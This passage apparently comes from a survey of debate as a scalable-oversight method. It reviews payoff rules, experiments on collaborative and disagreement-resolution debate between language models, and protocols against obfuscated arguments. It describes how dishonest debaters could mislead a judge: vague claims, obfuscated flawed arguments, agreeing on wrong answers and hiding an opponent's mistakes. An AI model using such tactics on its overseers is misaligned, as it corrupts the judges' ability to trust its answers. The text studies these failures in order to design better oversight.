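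A test of debaters would need a similar baseline, such as the same model without the latent aim. Experimenters could plant a harmless aim in one copy, like a preference for one hotel chain, and run both copies through the same debates. They would have to check that the copies win equally often and are equally accurate, since otherwise the aim is hurting the debater's performance and giving the opponent something to attack. They would also have to ask the judges, before and after each debate, about matters it did not cover. In the bridge case, they would ask who was to blame as well as whether the bridge is safe. They would need enough debates to tell a small lean from chance, and a record of how often the opponent noticed the lean and whether mentioning it changed any verdicts.

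A co-author of *Unexploitable search* suggested testing a countermeasure by taking a model trained on code with vulnerabilities and training it on the game. He would be fairly confident in the method if the rate of vulnerabilities fell back to normal after a number of training steps proportional to the number of bad examples. The equivalent result for a debater would be that its planted preference fades while its answers stay as accurate as before.

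## Do payoffs that let debaters agree serve the truth better?

Suppose Bob realises halfway through a zero-sum debate that Alice is right. He loses if he says so but may still win with a misleading reply, so the payoff rule gives him a reason to mislead. Some researchers regard this as a fault in the contest itself and have looked for payoffs or instructions that lead a debater to admit a mistake.

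### A penalty for defending a falsehood

Abram Demski proposed such a payoff in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). He assumed that whenever a proposal is bad, somebody could explain to the judge why, and he called such an explanation a defeater. Since a judge can also fall for a false defeater, he assumed that every false defeater has a defeater of its own. To make false defeaters unprofitable at every stage, he scored each reply separately:

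1. One debater makes a proposal.
2. The debaters take turns replying. The debate may end at random after any turn, and it ends anyway when nobody has more to say.
3. After each reply, the judge decides whether it defeats the argument before it, on the assumption that nobody will refute it.
4. If the reply seems decisive, its author gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing reply earns nothing.

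In his example, someone asks what to do with $100 they found. One AI recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon move to a building that doesn't allow pets, and recommends donuts for the office, which convinces the judge. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second AI concedes. Each AI has won 1 point and lost 2, so each finishes on −1. The game is non-zero-sum because every successful reply lowers their joint total by 1.

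The penalty has to be larger than the prize because a liar may get the last word. Suppose that Alice has truthfully refuted Bob, and that his only convincing reply is false. If he makes it, he gains 1 point at once. Let *p* be the probability that the debate ends before Alice can answer, and *k* the penalty if she does. Bob's expected gain from lying is

1 − *k*(1 − *p*)

With a penalty of 1, the game would be zero-sum and this would equal *p*, so lying would always be slightly better than conceding, which is worth 0. With a penalty of 2, it equals 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. The table assumes that *p* = 0.1 and that the debate goes no further than the next refutation. Its last two rows are for an honest debater facing a lie.

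| Situation | Choice | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has truthfully refuted Bob | Bob concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Alice has truthfully refuted Bob | Bob lies, and Alice will refute him if she can | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Bob has lied | Alice concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Bob has lied | Alice exposes him, but he has a 60% chance of a convincing false answer | 0.46 | −0.08 |

Points already lost don't affect these choices, so a debater who has lied once has no reason to keep lying. Honesty is an equilibrium because neither debater gains by being the first to lie, since the other would refute the lie at the next turn.

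The last row shows why the honest equilibrium may not be the only one. The penalty that stops Bob from lying also stops Alice from exposing him if she thinks he will probably find a convincing answer. With these numbers, a reply is worth making only when it has less than about a 56% chance of being refuted if the debate continues. The scoring therefore works if lies are more likely than that to be refuted and true criticisms are less likely. If the judge will accept some false reply to anything, a debater may do best to concede as early as possible, whether or not the opponent is telling the truth. Demski recognised this and compared the game in that case to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He did not claim to know how to train debaters to reach the honest equilibrium.

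In the comments, Rohin Shah questioned whether honesty needed a non-zero-sum payoff. If false replies eventually run out, an honest debater gets the last word in a long enough zero-sum debate. If they never run out, he argued, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes an honest argument from a dishonest one. He added that under Demski's rule the first debater could lie and the second might concede for fear of a false reply, which seemed to him worse than the zero-sum outcome. Demski then added a note to the essay admitting that he had not given much argument for non-zero-sum scoring. He still thought that false replies might always exist but be harder to find than true ones, in which case training might favour honesty.

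Part of his case doesn't depend on that dispute. Shah accepted that a losing debater in a zero-sum game would cling on in the hope of winning, though he did not think this would make dishonesty the better strategy. Demski's rule discourages clinging on, and it has two possible advantages in training. A statement's score depends only on how the judge receives it and the reply to it, so a debater doesn't have to plan many turns ahead. And if researchers could detect lying inside a neural network, they could penalise it without making the game unplayable, since both debaters are supposed to be honest. Demski feared that the same penalty would disrupt an ordinary debate, where the second speaker has to argue against a true answer. (That problem is smaller in the 2018 game, where both debaters may give the same answer.)

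His rule also has a practical cost. Two honest debaters would stop almost at once, so they would get little practice at catching lies.

### Competition, consensus and collaboration

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, the first version of which appeared in October 2025, compares three kinds of debate between language models. They differ in what each debater is supposed to want:

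| Kind of debate | Each debater's payoff | Main faults in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Probability that the judge picks its answer | Misread requirements and overconfident claims |
| Consensus-seeking | Probability that the debaters agree | Near copies of the other debater's argument |
| Collaborative | Information that its message adds about the true answer | Fewer of these faults, but still some overconfidence |

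The researchers call the faults in competitive and consensus-seeking debate "debate hacking". A competitive debater might tell the judge that a sound piece of work is "fundamentally flawed". In consensus-seeking debate, a strong model paired with a weaker one often gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement.

They also rank the three games in theory by how often an ideal judge would go wrong. Collaboration does at least as well as consensus, and consensus at least as well as competition. Competition comes last because it has a babbling equilibrium, in which the judge learns nothing from the messages. But the ranking uses the *worst* equilibrium of the competitive game and the *best* equilibrium of the other two. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time without help, and a game has one equilibrium that leaves this unchanged and another that raises it to 90%. The same game would score 70%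 if it were labelled competitive and 90% if it were labelled collaborative.

The collaborative game might do well even in its worst equilibrium, because a debater who knows something useful earns more by revealing it. But the debater has this incentive because the payoff already depends on the true answer, and a designer who knew that answer could just as well reward competitive debaters for being right.

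The competitive result also assumes cheap talk, so it doesn't cover debates in which the judge can check some of what the debaters say. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which competitive debate did inform the judge, and they claim only that competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything.

### Finding errors in another model's work

The main experiments used ReaLMistake, a benchmark of AI responses that people have checked for errors. The models examined 140 GPT-4 responses for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered.

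In the collaborative version, two models first examine a response separately. If they agree on whether it contains an error, their shared answer is the final verdict. If they disagree, each defends its own verdict before a judge, which is another instance of the first debater. The debaters are instructed to seek the truth together, quote evidence, adopt the opponent's valid points, name a possible weakness in their own argument and say how confident they are. They still defend opposite answers, so "collaborative" refers only to how they argue.

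The researchers scored each method with a measure called F2, which combines two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of responses flagged as faulty that really are faulty. Recall, *R*, is the share of faulty responses that the method flags. Then

*F2* = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision because missing an error is considered worse than raising a false alarm. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and come from ten runs with different random seeds. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

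| Debaters | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. Its lead over consensus-seeking debate was at most 2.6 points, though the difference in averages was statistically significant for all four pairs (p < 0.05). Pairing GPT-4o-mini with a weaker partner gave worse results than using GPT-4o-mini alone. Using Llama instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised the competitive score by 9 points but changed the collaborative score by less than half a point.

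But F2 exaggerates the gap. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a program that called every response faulty would have 62% precision and 100% recall. Its F2 would be about 89, higher than any average in the table. The next table shows this effect for GPT-4o-mini and Llama on the maths problems, using counts calculated from the scores published for a single run.

| Method | Responses flagged | Errors found, out of 87 | Correct verdicts, out of 140 | F2 |
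|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative debate | 135 | 87 | 92 (66%) | 90.1 |
| Competitive debate | 84 | 56 | 81 (58%) | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 129 | 85 | 94 (67%) | 89.1 |
| Calling everything faulty | 140 | 87 | 87 (62%) | 89.1 |

Collaborative debate found every error in this run because it flagged nearly everything. Its lead over competitive debate falls from 25 points to 8 when we count correct verdicts. On the question-answering task in the same run, the lead falls from 42 points of F2 to 11 points of accuracy (64% against 52%). Competitive debate still comes last, and does worse than calling everything faulty. But a good part of its low F2 comes from the judge being less willing to say "error", which doesn't necessarily mean the debaters misled the judge more.

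### Was it the incentive?

The two methods differed in which responses were debated, as well as in their instructions. Competitive debaters argued about every response, as in earlier experiments, so when both models had reached the same verdict, one had to argue for a verdict that neither had given. The collaborative method skipped the debate in these cases.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also let competitive debate skip the responses on which the models already agreed. This improved its results, but it still scored below collaborative debate for every pair. It also scored below a version of collaborative debate that skipped nothing, so skipping those responses explains only part of the difference. The extra requirements in the collaborative instructions explain little of it. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, removing the quotation system, the statements of confidence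 and the search for weaknesses in one's own argument lowered the average F2 by less than a point.

An independent rater also checked claims from the debates in which the models had disagreed. Collaborative debate had the largest share of claims that the evidence supported, and competitive debate had the largest share that the evidence contradicted. This shows more directly that the instructions affected what the debaters said, because it doesn't depend on how readily the judge answered "error".

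Competitive debate also got worse when it went on for longer. On a set of school maths problems, two small models debating competitively reached 88.4% accuracy with four model calls, but only 47.4% with eight and 56.4% with sixteen. Collaborative debate stayed at about 90% throughout, roughly the same as the better model alone. On 30 harder competition problems, with sixteen calls, collaborative debate solved six (20%), the better model alone solved four (13%) and competitive debate solved one (3%). These counts are so small that they support only a weak conclusion.

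Collaboration seems to help mainly when the models know different things. With a perfect judge that always sided with whichever model was right, pairing two different models would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. But when both debaters and the judge were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate averaged 80.9 on F2, compared with 82.2 for a single copy and 61.2 for competitive debate. This matters because self-play training uses copies, which differ least in what they know.

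None of these debaters was trained with a payoff. The researchers told the models what to aim for, and the models more or less complied. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* acknowledges this and suggests training debaters by rewarding them for the information they add, which a designer could do only on questions with known answers.

### Resolving a disagreement

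A second group of researchers let debaters change their minds. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow from human mediation, where a mediator helps two people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Two strong models answer a question separately, and the discussion begins only if they disagree.
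2. Each reads the other's reasoning and lists the points on which they conflict. The aim is to find the *crux*, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement turns on.
3. For each conflict, each model says whose argument is stronger. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns, or until they agree.
5. A weaker judge reads the final answers and reasoning and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer on which both models agree.

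In one of their examples, the debaters had to find which intermediate result leads to 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. GPT-4o answered 6, from 3 + 3, and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the turn after that, GPT-4o returned to 3/7 and Claude kept it, having found that the other solution left one of the sevens unused. The judge accepted their answer.

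Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions from more than 100 subjects. The researchers kept 620 cases in which one model in a pair was right and the other wrong. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, did badly when they answered these questions on their own. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In "double consultancy", each model argued its case for five turns without hearing the other.

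| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. Debate scored 49.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss, since one of the two answers was always right. Giving the judge two separate lectures also worked better than letting the models argue. But always taking the stronger model's first answer would have beaten all of these methods on average, and the discussion improved on that model's answers only for GLM and Kimi.

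A further experiment by Jiang and colleagues deals with part of this objection. They reduced the sample until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so always trusting the same one would have scored about 50%. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of the 12 combinations and averaged about 59% across all twelve, compared with about 42% for debate. The models were therefore doing more than deferring to whichever was generally better. On GPQA, where disagreement resolution scored between 66% and 77%, the discussion clearly moved them towards the truth.

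### Agreeing on the wrong answer

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude often moved away from the right answer. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, disagreement resolution was right on 38.6% of the questions in the original sample, although Claude's first answers were right on 63.6% of them. The two models almost always reached agreement, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer in about six discussions out of ten. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*.

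The judge, GPT-4o-mini, offered almost no protection against a wrong consensus. It was allowed to reject answers the models agreed on, but it accepted 605 of 607. It was weaker than the two models and, unlike the judge of a debate, saw no remaining disagreement between them.

The models' confidence was also little help in spotting wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence to probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then measured the squared difference from 1 if the model's answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong. The scores were about 0.1 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, and the researchers describe the models as well calibrated when right. But a model that said "high" every time would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The results are close to these scores, so a judge could learn little from a model's confidence.

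Their theoretical case for the protocol also depends on calibration. They prove that if each model's average squared error is at most *β*, both will reach the right answer at least 1 − 8*β* of the time. A very weak judge of a debate can do little better than chance, so disagreement resolution is better if *β* is small enough. On their three-level scale, though, *β* can't fall below 0.0625, even for a model that is always right. The guarantee therefore never exceeds 50%, and the case for the protocol has to rest on the experiments.

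Disagreement resolution had its largest advantage over debate in those experiments when the judge was weak. Jiang and colleagues grouped judges by how well they answered the questions alone. In the GPT-4o and Claude discussions, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest group, while debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Judges who can follow an argument seem to learn something from the conflict that a consensus leaves out.

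### Does silence still pay?

Kovařík objected that, under shared rewards, a debater might gain by keeping quiet about its opponent's mistakes. Debaters would do this only if silence increased their reward and they pursued that reward. Neither condition held in the experiments on collaborative debate and disagreement resolution, where the researchers instructed the models to report mistakes and a model lost nothing by doing so.

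Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They add that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest, which seems doubtful. If only one model is honest, it keeps objecting in front of the judge until a debate ends. In disagreement resolution, the dishonest model can persuade the honest one to agree, and then the judge hears no objection. GPT-4o would have been easy to persuade, since it switched to the other model's answer on 86% of its turns.

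The judge's habit of accepting any consensus would do more harm if the debaters shared a reward. Suppose a designer trained both models by rewarding them whenever the judge accepted their answer. If the judge accepted consensus as often as it did in the experiment, the models could earn the reward more than 99% of the time by agreeing on any answer, without looking for the crux. A model that pointed out a mistake would prolong the discussion and risk ending it in disagreement, so it would do better to stay silent, for the reason Kovařík gave.

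The consensus-seeking debates are a mild version of this. Their instructions steered the models towards agreement, and strong models dropped correct objections even though no reward depended on agreeing. Training on a reward for agreement would probably make this more common.

Prompts may also be a poor guide to the effects of a payoff. In a side experiment on 126 GPQA questions, Jiang and colleagues told one of the models either to seek the other's approval or to put correctness before agreement. The number of correct verdicts stayed between 84 and 86. If an explicit instruction to please the other model changes so little, a designer can't learn much from prompted models about models that have learned over thousands of debates what earns a reward.

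The case against purely competitive debate is stronger as a criticism of what competition does to weak judges than as an argument for joint rewards. When the models had to defend fixed answers, those judges did about as well as chance, and longer arguments could make the results much worse. But the best results for collaborative debate came from models that still defended opposite answers while admitting each other's valid points. These results support telling debaters to concede what is true, but they don't show that rewarding debaters jointly would make them do it.

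## How do protocols keep a dishonest argument from paying?

A designer who keeps the zero-sum payoff can still change what the debaters have to commit to, who picks the point in dispute, and how much the judge checks. The aim is to make honesty the best reply to anything the opponent might do, without requiring more work than the debaters and the judge can do.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the 2018 rules with human debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win, and wrote new rules to stop most of them. One new rule removes the incentive to exaggerate probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Alice honestly says 98%, and Bob says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever estimate is closer to the outcome, Bob wins 98% of the time. The new rule keeps the game zero-sum but compares the logarithms of the probabilities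 that the debaters gave to the actual outcome. Bob then gains 0.02 if the claim is true and loses 5.3 if it is false, an average loss of about 0.09.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

A dishonest debater can also say something vague and decide later what it meant. Suppose Bob recommends his island by saying that the ferry runs all season. If Alice objects that the traveller arrives in October, Bob replies that the season lasts until November. If she objects that fares are double during the season, he replies that it ends in September. The debate follows only one of these objections, so Bob never has to give both replies.

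Cross-examination removes this option. The protocol saves a copy of Bob from when he made the statement, and Alice can ask the copy for the date the season ends. The copy doesn't know which objection the debate later followed, so it can't choose the convenient date. If it says September, the ferry has stopped before the traveller arrives. If it says November, the traveller pays double. If Bob then contradicts his copy, Alice can quote both answers to the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that this is easy with a language model, because the designer can query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

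Cross-examination catches a debater who makes up details as the debate goes on. It does much less against a false argument that is consistent from the start. Barnes and Christiano also found a kind of false argument that none of their rules could stop.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice argues for a false answer in 100 steps. All 100 must be true for the argument to work, but exactly one is false. Each step summarises further reasoning that the debaters must unpack before the judge can check it, and they have time to unpack only one step. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which step is false. This is called an obfuscated argument. If Bob, her opponent, picks a step at random to unpack, the judge finds the error 1% of the time.

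The judge could become more suspicious and reject any long argument when the opponent insists that it must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest Bob would then insist on this about sound arguments too:

| How the judge decides | Alice wins with 100 sound steps | Alice wins with one hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument unless the checked step is wrong | 100% | 99% |
| Rejects it whenever Bob insists that some step is wrong | 0% | 0% |

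Bob would gain by exposing the flaw, but he can't find it. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, Alice averages 0.98 with the false argument. She would average 0 if she and Bob both gave the true answer and were evenly matched, so a zero-sum payoff trains her to obfuscate.

Increasing the penalty Alice transfers to Bob when the judge finds a flaw doesn't easily solve this. Alice no longer gains on average from the false argument once the penalty is more than 99 times the prize. But if the judge wrongly rejects one sound step in 100, the same penalty means she also loses on average from honest arguments.

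Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks a value *X* and claims that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. If an opponent could reliably tell which, they could use that ability to factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test.

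The researchers were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

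Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano worked through less than half of one and already had about 30 claims. On the claims simple enough to judge, the debaters' largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

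They concluded that a judge may be able to trust only those arguments where a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were false. Such an argument is either small enough to search or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make its conclusion false. Researchers have since tried protocols that rely on each kind.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. They call their protocol doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of the debaters as well as the judge. In its simplest form:

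1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step.
2. Bob reads the steps and either accepts them or points to one that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Alice can no longer rely on hiding the flaw, because she has to spell out all 100 steps. The theory assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge each step, so Bob can go through them until he finds the false one.

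For a task of *T* steps, each debater's work is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge's time grows only with log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can always win within these limits, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

This result treats human judgement as fixed, but people often disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also describe a version in which Alice predicts how likely people are to give a certain judgement. For example, she reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she expects three-quarters of people to say its method is clearly flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Holland and colleagues later added their check for drift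 to this version.

Errors too small to notice in any single prediction can still add up. The theorem therefore requires that if every prediction is off by at most *δ*, the chance of a given final result changes by at most *Kδ*, and the designer has to know *K*. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that rate.

The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K* is far below the square root of *T*. For a task of a million steps, *K* has to be far below 1,000. The constants are also large. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues write the protocol, a challenge at *K* = 1 requires nearly 20 million samples of human judgement. A proof can use large constants, and a practical version might need far fewer samples, but even a number that doesn't grow with the length of the task can be too large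 to collect.

The larger burden falls on Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI programmer, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For some tasks that an AI system can do quickly, any written justification may be too long for anyone to produce.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

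Prover-estimator debate lets the debaters unpack only part of an argument, and it doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw with that probability decides between true and false, and Alice receives a small starting reward if the result matches her answer.
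2. Alice says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and an agreed rule works out whether the original claim would then hold.
5. Alice gains or loses according to how far this result is from Bob's earlier probability, and in which direction.
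6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 for it.
7. When they reach a subclaim simple enough for the judge, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

The reward in step 5 is

*w* · *a* · (*z* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability and *z* is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Alice's challenge *a* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight *w* grows from round to round and reaches 1 at the judge's ruling. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

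Suppose Alice makes her false argument of 100 steps and, for simplicity, that the judge can rule on any one of them. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This gives each step a probability of 99%. Every random draw contains one false step, so the conclusion fails every time, as Bob said it would, and Alice earns nothing from the draw. She then has to challenge his estimate of a single step. She can't identify the false one, so her chosen step is true 99% of the time. Her average reward depends on the probability Bob gave:

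| Bob's probability for each step | Alice says "too low" | Alice says "too high" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Bob loses if he overestimates or underestimates, as long as Alice can tell which he has done. If his estimate is 99%, she has nothing to exploit, even though he doesn't know where the flaw is.

### What stability demands

Bob could use the same trick dishonestly. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but Bob again says the conclusion is false and that one unknown step is wrong. Alice can now safely say his 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01 when the judge finds the step true. If she gains so little, Bob may benefit from lying.

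The protocol therefore requires an honest Alice to have a *stable* argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the probability of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, the probability of error in the conclusion is at most *ρε*. An argument in which all 100 steps must hold is only 100-stable, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail.

Now suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 studies of a drug found it effective, and suppose 66 of them did. Her conclusion fails only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong. To make it fail in every draw, Bob has to give the 66 studies an average error probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%, so the argument is 3.9-stable.

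The designer chooses the largest *ρ* to allow and sets the weights to match. With *ρ* = 4 and a single split into subclaims, the starting reward is 1/16, the check after the split has a weight of 1/4, and the judge's ruling has a weight of 1. If Bob denies a true claim but is honest about the subclaims, the draw contradicts him and he loses 0.25. His other option is to doubt each subclaim just enough to keep his story consistent:

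| Alice's true argument | Bob's doubt about each subclaim | Alice's reward if Bob is honest | Alice's reward if Bob lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree | 26% | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

When Bob lies, he loses 0.2 against the drug argument but gains 0.05 against the 100-step argument. Alice can therefore expect to win only with stable arguments. If she knows a true answer but can support it only with a fragile argument, the protocol rejects her answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accepts this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one. It suggests that a proof-checking program might instead handle mathematical proofs, which depend on every step.

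The two main guarantees concern Alice's average reward when the debaters split claims *d* times. An honest Alice with stable arguments can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If she often answers wrongly, some Bob can hold her close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions that she answers correctly. This limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, so a fragile argument may cost her a deserved reward but doesn't let her profit from a lie. (The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

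The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she may still get away with a particular lie. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and that Bob then finds a good reply. The theorem proves that such a Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but it does not prove that training would find him. The proof constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it.

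"Moderately" also depends on the number of subclaims, *q*, because the bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*). That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about 10^90 for 100. The examples above illustrate the payoffs, but the theorem guarantees that Bob's work is manageable only if Alice splits a claim into a few parts at a time.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out a computation in full, and Bob points to one faulty step. The judge reads where the step is, what Alice wrote there and the two values it depends on. If the computation has *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, rounded up. For 100 steps, that is seven bits to locate the step and three to check it.

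Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debate can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. The new result is that the judge needs to read very few bits for any of these problems, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. It can't grow much more slowly, because any problem whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the question requires the judge to read at least log₂ *n* bits.

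Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits a judge must read at around 20 for a million-bit question, but that is the minimum. Their formula gives up to 43 if checking the debate takes a computation with *n*² steps. That is still very few, but a person may take much longer than a computer to read a bit that records, say, whether a study is sound.

The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob could find the flaw in any obfuscated argument, so the theorem doesn't cover the problem that Barnes and Christiano found. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open question.

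### Picking the subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* deals with obfuscated arguments and covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but with simpler rules. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. At the end, the judge rules on the last subclaim reached.

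Bob gives more weight to the subclaims that matter more. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This sum is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, and it equals *ρ* in the stability condition. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims are together enough to overturn it, so their total weight is at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*.

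| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 | 100 | 1% |

With a limit of 4, Alice may use only the first of these arguments. Obfuscation gains her nothing there, because Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the papers, not which of them are unsound.

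Over *d* rounds, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, which is 1 in 64 with *ρ* = 4 and three rounds. A liar could win almost all debates at those odds, so the protocol repeats the debate and requires Alice to win every time. After 191 repetitions, a lie has at most a 5% chance of surviving. Checking every subclaim would take far longer, since splitting each claim into 99 parts three times produces 970,299 of them.

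This guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other debater does, so Bob no longer needs to tailor his reply to Alice's particular strategy. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this should make training much more stable.

But the theory assumes the judge always rules correctly on the final subclaim. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final subclaims, an honest Alice would win all 191 repetitions only about 15% of the time. A designer would have to let her lose a few and run many more debates to tell the judge's mistakes from her lies.

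*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking for judgements. The proof assumes that every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and that no two final subclaims ask the same question. With *m* checks after *d* rounds, the judge's chance of accepting a true claim can then differ from its chance of accepting some false claim by at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*, even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole argument. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, ten checks allow a difference of at most 16 percentage points. Splitting a fragile argument more gradually doesn't help either. If Alice divides 128 necessary steps in half seven times, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but *ρ*^*d* is 2⁷ = 128, the same as for a single split into 128 steps.

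### Players who want only to win

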